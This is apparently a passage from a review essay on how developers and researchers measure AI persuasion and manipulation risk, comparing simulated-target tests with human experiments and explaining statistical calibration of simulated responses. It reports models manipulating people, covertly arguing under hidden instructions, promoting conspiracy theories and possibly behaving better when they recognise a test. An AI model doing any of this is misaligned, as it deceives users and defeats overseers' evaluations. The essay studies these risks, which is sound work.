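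The data support a weaker claim than Zaman and colleagues' conclusion that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, because the five scores measure very different acts. The debate score depends on whether the jurors' beliefs moved, and the sales score on how many answers were false or misleading. A third score is the number of tokens a model keeps for itself instead of contributing to a common pool, and a fourth is the bias in a private rating the model gives before any discussion. Keeping tokens and giving a biased rating may be bad behaviour, but neither influences anybody. The study also covers only six models, so a single rank correlation can easily be off by 0.45 in either direction.

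Their findings on what triggers manipulation are more useful for designing tests. When a task tempted models to misstate facts, they manipulated more as the truth became less convenient. When a task tempted them to misrepresent their own plans or take manipulative actions, their instructions and incentives mattered more. The researchers correctly predicted that this second pattern would hold in a sixth environment, where the model sorted someone's email under a hidden instruction to suppress certain topics. A test that varies only the instructions could therefore miss most of the manipulation in a sales conversation, where the temptation is to misstate facts.

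Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether the models recognised that they were in a test. In any test with a simulated target, a model that recognises the conversation is staged may behave better than it would with a customer, and the developer would see only the good behaviour.

### Checks against human judgement

A review by Dementaviciute and colleagues found comparisons with human data for only some automated methods. Methods that score an argument's text agreed strongly with human judgements, but agreement was mixed for methods that measure a change in belief or behaviour. Most tests with a simulated target are of the second kind. Simulated targets' reactions are exaggerated and uneven compared with those of real people, which fits the mixed agreement.

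Of the nine tests compared, Rationale was the only one that had both a judge and human verdicts released by the original researchers. GPT-4o agreed with 77 percent of those verdicts. But Rationale has no simulated target, so that agreement rate does not show whether GPT-4.1 mini gave in when a person would have.

Human ratings also have limits as a standard. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared 22 human and AI debaters using 9,702 human judgements. All nine AI versions took the top places for persuasiveness, but they dropped substantially when formal rules of argument decided the winner. A test can match what people find persuasive but show little about whether the arguments are sound, which is part of what separates rational persuasion from manipulation.

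### What developers do with the results

The o1 system card from December 2024 listed four persuasion tests, and in two of them people judged the model's writing. The GPT-4.5 card, published a few months later, listed only MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which use a simulated target. OpenAI rated both models "medium" for persuasion risk, though the GPT-4.5 card included no new human data.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) relies on MakeMeSay alone, with the smaller Grok-3-Mini as the target and a limit of 15 turns. Grok 4.1's win rate was zero, down from 13 percent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that it did not believe the model posed risks from advanced persuasion capabilities. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one word game. The card reports no other outcome, so a reader cannot tell whether Grok 4.1 failed to steer the conversation, said the codeword itself or made the target suspicious.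 xAI removed safeguards for the test, which makes refusals less likely but does not rule them out.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) lists no persuasion test, although it still lists tests of honesty and sycophancy. Google DeepMind instead tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation using recruited participants.

Regulation gives developers a reason to keep testing in some form. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. They also recommend using several tasks chosen for the risk in question and reporting refusals separately from successes. These requests take little extra work, since a developer that has run the conversations already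 has a record of the refusals.

Simulated targets are still good for screening. A developer can run the same game on every new version of a model, and a sudden rise in the score is a reason to test that version with people. A low score is much weaker evidence of what the model can do, because the model may have declined the task or be good at a kind of persuasion the game does not test.

OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits in the GPT-4.5 card. It was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and how often people see a message. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game includes. OpenAI also described its results as likely lower bounds, since better prompting or additional tools might raise a model's score. That is a reasonable claim about how well GPT-4.5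 can manipulate GPT-4o, but it doesn't apply to people, who may be much harder to persuade to give up $100 than a model that has just been given the money in a prompt.

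## Experiments on AI manipulation and misuse with human participants

When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, it measured how often people changed their minds and whether they then committed money to their choice. A language model simulating a participant would have to reproduce both behaviors. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They divided participants about equally between one-sided cards and two versions of the model, both with a hidden goal such as promoting a risky fund. One version was instructed not to deceive anyone, and the other was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

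### Finance, policy and health

The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those whose first answer went against the goal of the model or the cards. It also shows how many gave up or risked part of a bonus by staking it on their chosen funds, donating it to a civic organisation or spending it on a trial of a supplement. The funds, organisations and supplements were all fictitious.

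| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed many minds in finance and policy, but it had a statistically significant effect on what people did with their money only in finance. That effect is hard to interpret because participants staked the bonus on whatever allocation they had settled on, so the conversation may only have made them more confident in it. In the policy experiments, talking to the model also raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 34 percent to about 40 percent.

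Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 / 175 = 1.87. The odds for the cards were 153 / 282 = 0.54, so the odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54 ≈ 3.4. The same calculation gives 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health.

The ranking of the domains depends partly on the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio for finance would have been about 2.2. Even a simulation that reproduced every conversation accurately would estimate the wrong effect if its simulated readers reacted to the cards differently from people.

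Participants also rated the health model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the models in the other domains, possibly because safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A simulated target would need to lose interest in such a conversation, as people did.

Results differed between countries on every outcome in every domain, mostly because India differed from the other two. Indian participants were more likely to make commitments on health and policy, in principle or with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their initial beliefs. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they show that people in the three countries respond differently to one-sided information, but not that the model was more effective in one country than another.

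### More manipulation, about the same effect

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a goal. Yet the model was barely more persuasive with the instructions, and the difference was not significant on any of the four policy outcomes.

People were less likely to move toward the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear or guilt made the model less persuasive, because it may have used them when someone was already resisting.

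Errors in counting manipulative replies probably weaken the correlations too. The language model that counted them was right on 95 percent of clear examples but only 57 percent of deliberately difficult ones. Still, a developer could not have used these counts to predict which version would change more minds. In the PUPPET conversations, too, manipulation scores were only weakly related to belief change.

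Akbulut and colleagues also generated policy conversations with simulated participants, whose prompts made them more or less expert and more or less resistant. This allows a direct comparison of how often the model manipulated:

| Model's instructions | With real people | With simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Goal and manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The simulation got the order right and found the same three most common tactics, but its rates were more than twice those in the human study. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from people in ways that drew out more manipulation. The prompts may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers could give the model more adversarial ones when no real person was in the conversation. Developers should not treat rates from simulated conversations as the rates customers would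 encounter.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in the DeepMind study had to discuss the topic for at least five exchanges, but outside a study people can go weeks without mentioning it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

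Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of covert campaign has little effect in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about how well covert arguments work on someone who hears them. Suppose the policy came up for only one person in ten, and each of those people moved by 0.36 SD, as much as after an open conversation. The average across the whole group would be

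0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.036 SD,

which is almost exactly the observed effect. Covert arguments that reached everyone but hardly worked would give the same average. The open conversation also came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

Covert persuasion can be much more effective when the subject is sure to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the rate at which people chose the sponsored books. All of them had come to pick a book, and few would have had a firm opinion about which one, whereas people may have held their views on economic policy for years.

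A test with a simulated target usually starts with the two models already discussing the subject, so it can only measure what happens after exposure. To simulate the eight-week experiment, a researcher would also need to reproduce what people ask a chatbot on an ordinary day and how often those conversations turn to economic policy.

### What people know about the persuader

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. The conversations covered 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before, and disclosure reduced the effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. The statistical method pulls the estimates for separate issues toward one another, so the reduction may be less uniform than it looks, but the overall direction is clear. The eight-week experiment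 therefore doesn't show that openness makes persuasion stronger. Its open conversation probably did better because it guaranteed a discussion of the policy.

People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it.

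A simulated target should therefore argue less when its prompt identifies the persuader as an AI. Researchers could easily check this by running the same simulated conversations with both descriptions and comparing how often the target objects.

Conversation can also change opinions when the model has no instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six ordinary models. Individual ratings moved by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that movement is noise. The average shifts resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced material and question experts before giving their opinions again. Opinions converged in those polls but spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in a control group. If language models simulating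 the participants all moved toward the same sensible answer, the study would miss any such increase in spread.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive humans in four experiments with 6,923 people. Three were about British policy issues. Participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

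| Human persuaders | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, and none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had picked the issues themselves and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

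When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With the limits, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number predicted persuasion very well.

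Participants who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for simulation, because a simulated target running on a capable model may recognise many false claims that these participants missed. It might therefore resist a persuader who wins people over with many invented statistics. The developer would have to match the target's knowledge, as well as its opinions, to a person's.

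### Ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same issues, typically about ten months after their conversation. For these conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

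Both the large immediate effect and the small later one matter for safety. If a persuader needs a decision today, such as a vote or a payment, the relevant effect is 12.9 points. For a campaign to change what the public believes next year, the effect is likely to be closer to 1.9 points, unless people have many such conversations. A test with simulated targets can't show this decline if it ends with the last message. A researcher could ask the model to answer as the same person would ten months later, but the answer would be the model's forecast of how fast opinions fade.

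### Beliefs and actions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

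*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Only people who completed the form on a separate website counted as having signed. Talking to an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

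The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, the correlation across eight strategies was 0.18. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose among several techniques.

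These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. For the eight strategies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link between attitudes and actions is still possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, a developer can't assume that the conversation that shifts beliefs the most will also lead to the most action.

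One reason may be that beliefs and actions changed in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Many automated tests use a simulated target that starts out opposed to the persuader, so they could miss people who already agree and only need encouragement to act. Asking the target whether it would sign doesn't solve this, since a model only has to type "yes", while a person has to visit a website and accept future emails.

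### Promoting conspiracy theories

The experiments so far mostly involved ordinary politics or a respectable charity. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious kind of misuse in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. This goes further than the test in which GPT-4 only picked out existing anti-vaccine posts, because here the model made the false case itself and answered people's objections.

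The models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and neither effect was consistently larger on average. Participants found the model more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. However, very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. Arguing against it also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while promoting it had little effect on the posts.

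A simulation could match the average belief shift in both groups and still get the consequences of that shift wrong. It would also need to reproduce the finding that people who became more inclined to believe a theory did not spread it much more, at least in a mock post written during a study.

The experiments also tested safeguards. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 refused to promote them almost every time. Corrections after the conversation reversed the harm, which helps explain how researchers could run such a study ethically.

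### Novices in a laboratory

Another fear about misuse is that AI could help an untrained person carry out dangerous biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested a harmless version of this. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone on tasks that model parts of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biological questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

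Five of the 76 participants who had only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose language models really doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048.

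The expected difference of 0.066 is only 1.4 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. A trial of this size would detect such a doubling only about a quarter of the time.

The results contradict what most forecasters expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 77 people predicted the outcome before it was known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table shows their median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

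| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a success rate of 27 percent, about 21 novices in the group with language models would have succeeded. Only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating how often novices would succeed with the internet alone. They predicted a rate more than four times the actual one, and expected language models to increase that predicted rate by only a third. The superforecasters predicted a realistic internet-only rate and expected language models to double it. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but one plausible explanation is that specialists find it hard to imagine lacking skills they have used for years.

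After the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also expected newer models to help more, with a median forecast of 11 percent success if someone repeats the trial in 2030.

### Why a novice is hard to simulate

A developer might want to replace the 153 novices with simulated ones and have them ask a new model for help. To play a novice, a model has to act without using knowledge it already has. This problem usually doesn't arise when a model simulates a voter's opinion, because it can give the voter's answer even if it also knows the arguments on the other side.

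The difficulty is clearest in the control group, which is supposed to consist of people without a language model, because every simulated novice is a language model. Suppose that 10 percent of real novices would succeed alone and 30 percent with an AI assistant, a benefit of 20 percentage points. If the simulated novices already know most of what the assistant could tell them, 40 percent might succeed alone and 45 percent with help. The simulated benefit would be only 5 percentage points, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the assistant was nearly harmless.

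A model told to act ignorant might leave out technical words but still ask exactly the question that leads to the right answer, whereas a real novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong. An older or smaller model knows less, but the gaps in its knowledge may differ from those of real novices. Researchers could check this by giving real and simulated novices the same quiz before they start, then comparing which questions each group gets wrong as well as how many.

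Simulated novices also lack physical skill. The novices in the trial had to handle equipment and keep living cells healthy over time. A simulated novice can only write that it followed a step, and the researcher then has to decide whether the step worked. If another language model makes that decision, the result reflects only the two models' assumptions about laboratory work. A simulation could still help test whether an assistant's explanations are clear and correct, but novices need more than good explanations.

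Forecasting the trial avoids part of this problem because a forecaster can use everything it knows about biology and beginners. However, the virologists' predictions suggest that detailed knowledge of the subject is not enough for an accurate forecast.

### The limits of human trials

Trials with people also have weaknesses, so a simulation that disagrees with a trial is not necessarily wrong. Most participants in the persuasion studies were paid volunteers from online platforms. The people who talked to AI in the expert comparison earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation that many people would have left if they weren't being paid. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey.

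Several of the largest effects may depend on that attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of extremists using AI to recruit and of influence campaigns using it to produce content in many languages. These reports are compatible with Tadepalli's argument because they show that people are using AI for persuasion, but not that it is working. The institute has run studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years, so what is mainly missing is evidence from outside studies.

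The stakes in these experiments were also small. For ethical reasons, participants risked a few dollars or pounds at most. People with more to lose might be more careful, but they might also be frightened, ill or in a hurry, and experiments with small bonuses can't show how they would respond to manipulation in those conditions.

A researcher could get more realistic results by not telling people about the experiment, but this raises its own ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of AI agents that covertly argued with people on ChangeMyView in a field experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. The forum's moderators objected to the unauthorised experiment, and the researchers stopped it.

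Results from human participants also go out of date. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 SD). The studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their results varied widely. A year later, AI was beating champion debaters. Earlier research had also found AI no more persuasive than ordinary campaign materials, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

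The Active Site trial has the same problem, since it tested models from mid-2025. Repeating it would take another eight weeks in a laboratory, and developers may release new models before the results are ready.

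## Combining simulated responses with a human sample

A developer that can't afford a human trial for every new model might check simulated participants against people in one trial and, if their answers match, use only simulated participants in later studies. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". They argue that it can help researchers decide what to study but can't confirm a result. To confirm a result, they recommend recruiting some people for the new study and using their answers to correct the simulated ones.

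### Why earlier agreement is not enough

Two conditions would have to hold before simulated answers could simply replace human ones. The first is that the model was not trained on the study's materials or similar ones. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their training data, so researchers can usually meet this condition only by using material newer than the model.

The simulation's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study compares, which is a harder condition to meet. In the earlier investment example, people put 50 percent of their money in the risky fund without talking to the model and 58 percent after talking to it. Suppose simulated investors put in 48 and 60 percent. Each simulated average is only 2 points off, and the two errors cancel across the whole sample, but the simulated treatment effect is 12 points instead of 8.

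Estimates can be wrong even when the model's labels are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

Researchers need human results from a new study to check that the simulation's errors are unrelated to the treatment in that study, but if they already had enough human results, they would not need the simulation.

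Earlier agreement between simulated and human responses supports a statistical guarantee in one situation, when the topics tested on people are a random sample from a list fixed in advance. Suppose a developer lists 200 topics, tests people on a random 40 of them, and measures how far the simulation's results are from the human ones. Because the 40 were chosen at random, the developer can estimate the average error on the other 160, with a margin of uncertainty. The estimate doesn't apply to topics outside the list or to a different persuader.

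### The case for simulating first

Defenders of simulation mostly stop short of claiming that it can fully replace human participants. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They list generalisation to new contexts among the unsolved problems, so they disagree with Hullman's group less than the papers' titles suggest.

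Hullman and colleagues call this use "simulate-then-validate", because researchers check the simulated results with human participants. It works best when the simulation only has to reveal a fault in the study itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that examines the reasoning of simulated participants to check whether different demographic groups would understand a question as the researcher intended. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports four preregistered studies in which simulated data reproduced how questionnaire items group together by the trait they measure. The simulated data were reliable for groups but not for individuals, which is enough for a first draft of a questionnaire.

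Using simulations to choose which interventions to test on people is riskier. Social scientists often look for small effects, and even a slight bias in the simulation can hide a real effect or create a false one. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes concerned smaller effects. A false positive leads to only one unnecessary human test. A false negative can be worse, because it goes unnoticed if nobody tests the rejected interventions on people. Doudkin and colleagues did not test theirs. A developer could guard against this by including a few randomly chosen rejects in the human study.

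Other defenders point to people researchers cannot recruit. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) gives executives, political leaders, historical figures and members of isolated communities as examples. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) built simulated chief executives from the public statements of real ones and compared their moral reasoning with that of human participants. The paper presents the simulations as a complement to human respondents, not a substitute.

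This is a fair argument for exploration, since a rough idea of how executives might respond can be better than none. But there are no human results to check the simulation against, as with studies that would be unethical to run.

### Predictions outside the range of the data

Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, show how testing a model on cases withheld from its training data can mislead researchers into believing that it generalises. They studied a method that converts a text into a long list of numbers and then fits a regression to predict how people respond to the text.

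One of their datasets has descriptions of 777 diseases and people's ratings of how severe each one is. When they withheld a random third of the diseases, the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the real ratings. When they instead withheld the most or least severe third, the predictions were badly off, and the average trend could reverse.

Withholding a random third of the diseases is an easy test because most of the withheld diseases resemble others in the training data, so the regression can interpolate between them. It can't do this for a disease more severe than any in the data. Similarly, a regression trained on people with no or moderate sleep deprivation might predict that severe deprivation is about as harmful as moderate deprivation, because that is the most similar case in its data.

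Another of their tests used a game in which people choose repeatedly between two options. The regression predicted randomly withheld choices with an accuracy of 0.72, but it strongly exaggerated the difference between conditions that the experiment was designed to measure.

These results don't show that simulated participants will fail in the same way. Schlegelmilch and Dome used small, older language models to process text, not to play people, and withholding cases by their outcome is an unusually hard test. But a safety test is supposed to detect a persuader more effective than its predecessors, and that case falls outside the range of earlier data.

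### Correcting a simulated average

Statistical calibration uses people from the new study itself. Let Y be a person's real belief shift after talking to an AI persuader, and let f be the shift of a simulated copy of that person. Across the population,

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

This is true however bad the simulation is. The developer can estimate the average of f cheaply, by simulating a large number N of people. The average gap between human and simulated shifts requires a smaller number n of real participants, each with a simulated copy. The calibrated estimate is therefore

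(average of f over N simulated people) + (average of Y − f over n participants).

Suppose 10,000 simulated people move by 12 points on average. The developer also recruits 200 real people, who move by 4 points on average, while their simulated copies move by 11.5. The simulation overstates the movement of these 200 people by 11.5 − 4 = 7.5 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 points.

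If the simulation adds 8 points to everyone's shift, the first term is 8 points too high and the second is 8 points too low, so the exaggeration cancels out. The estimate is slightly above the participants' own average of 4 because their simulated copies shifted a little less than the other simulated people did, which suggests that the sample happened to include people who are harder to persuade.

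According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), survey statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and causal inference researchers developed it independently in the 1990s. Machine learning researchers now call it prediction-powered inference.

The correction removes bias only under certain assumptions:

- The participants must come from the same population as the simulated people, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. If only patient people sign up, the correction will be right for patient people.
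- The developer must use the same model, prompt and settings for the participants' copies as for everyone else.
- Nobody may have trained or tuned the simulation on the answers of these participants, since the gap would then look smaller than it is for other people.
- A copy's profile may contain only information from before the conversation.

Even then, the estimate is right on average over many possible samples. One small sample can still give a poor correction.

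### How much the simulated answers add

An unbiased estimate is available without any simulation, by averaging the human answers. The simulated answers are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise. To see when they do, rewrite the estimate with a weight w:

estimate = (human average) + w × (average of f over N simulated people − average of f over n copies).

With w = 1 this is the calibrated estimate above, and with w = 0 it ignores the simulation. Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of human and simulated shifts, and let r be the correlation between a person's shift and that of the person's copy. If N is so large that its average has practically no noise, the variance of the estimate is

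(σ_Y² + w²σ_f² − 2w r σ_Y σ_f) / n.

The variance is smallest when w = r σ_Y / σ_f. Substituting this weight gives

σ_Y² (1 − r²) / n.

An estimate from the human answers alone has a variance of σ_Y² / n, so adding the simulated responses multiplies the variance by 1 − r². This has the same effect as increasing the number of participants from n to n / (1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Variance remaining | Extra effective participants |
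|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.36 | 87% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 96% |

In the earlier example, suppose r is 0.36 and human shifts vary twice as much as simulated ones. The best weight is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, and the estimate becomes 4 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 4.36 points.

Without a weight, the correction can make an estimate less precise. If human and simulated answers vary equally, this happens whenever their correlation, r, is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned weight to prevent this. In large samples, an estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as one from the human answers alone.

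*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns these results into formulas for planning a study. If a study recruits n people and simulates N extra people, the variance factor is 1 − r² × N / (n + N). Simulating as many extra people as the study recruits therefore gives half of the largest possible reduction in variance. For a comparison of two groups, the formula applies within each group. For a change from before to after, r is the correlation between real and simulated changes. A simulated target that mostly repeats its starting belief could match people's final ratings well without predicting whose beliefs will change.

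The r in this formula is a correlation across individuals, so the correlation of 0.85 between simulated and human treatment effects in survey experiments doesn't apply. Digital twins built from 500 answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the person's own answers, which would add 4 percent. GPT-4o's predictions of belief shifts in the PUPPET conversations reached a correlation of 0.46, but they relied on transcripts, which don't exist for people the developer never recruited.

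### Gains in practice

The gains from real studies are mostly close to what these correlations imply. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions. Working backwards through the formula gives

r² = (1 − 10,000 / 11,275) × 110,000 / 100,000 ≈ 0.124,

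or r ≈ 0.35. They also report gains of up to 14 percent when another team used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to two large surveys.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) applied calibration to two experiments from the digital twin study, each with 600 participants. The experiments tested whether people choose green energy or organ donation more often when it is the default. GPT-5.4 predicted each participant's response under both defaults.

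In the green energy experiment, using simulated responses without calibration reversed the estimated effect of the default. The effect was 25 percentage points among people, but −20 points when the researchers filled in each participant's missing response (the one under the other default) with a simulated one. With calibration, the estimate stayed at 25 points and its standard error fell from 4.0 to 3.7 points. For organ donation, where r was only 0.13, calibration reduced the variance by 2 percent, while the unweighted correction raised it by 36 percent.

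In an experiment, the simulated answers can correct for chance differences between the groups, and Arbour and colleagues did not need any extra simulated people to do this. If the treatment group happens to include more people who are likely to choose green energy according to the simulation, the analysis lowers the estimated effect accordingly. An ordinary regression that includes the simulated answers as a covariate makes this adjustment automatically.

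Information collected about participants before an experiment can also reduce the variance, sometimes by more than simulated responses do. In an experiment on an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3 percent, users' earlier behaviour by 15.5 percent, and the two together by 16.4 percent. A persuasion study already records each person's belief before the conversation, so a developer should check how much further the simulation reduces the variance once that rating is used.

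*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reports the largest gain. It used GPT-4o mini in three studies to pick which of two papers was more likely to be cited, which of two defendants was more likely to be arrested again, and which of two students was more likely to score higher on an algebra test. The model did not answer as a participant in any of them.

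| Study | Extra effective participants or papers |
|---|---|
| Citations of papers in *Science* | nearly 50% |
| Default for green energy | 16% |
| Attitudes in two large surveys | up to 14% |
| Decisions in moral dilemmas | up to 13% |
| Algebra scores | 3% |
| Default for organ donation | 2% |
| New arrests of defendants | none |

The citation study included abstracts, which gave the language model information that an ordinary regression could not use directly. Its gains also differed between journals, even though the task was the same. In the defendant study, the model relied heavily on criminal history, which did not predict new arrests in that sample. Lowe and colleagues had first asked the model whether each defendant would be arrested again, and it answered no every time. That answer would have been right for many defendants, but making the same prediction for everyone adds no precision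 because it cannot correlate with the outcomes.

Better models may raise r, but people's inconsistency limits how high it can go, because it is hard for any model to predict someone whose answers would change by next week.

### Equivalent sample size

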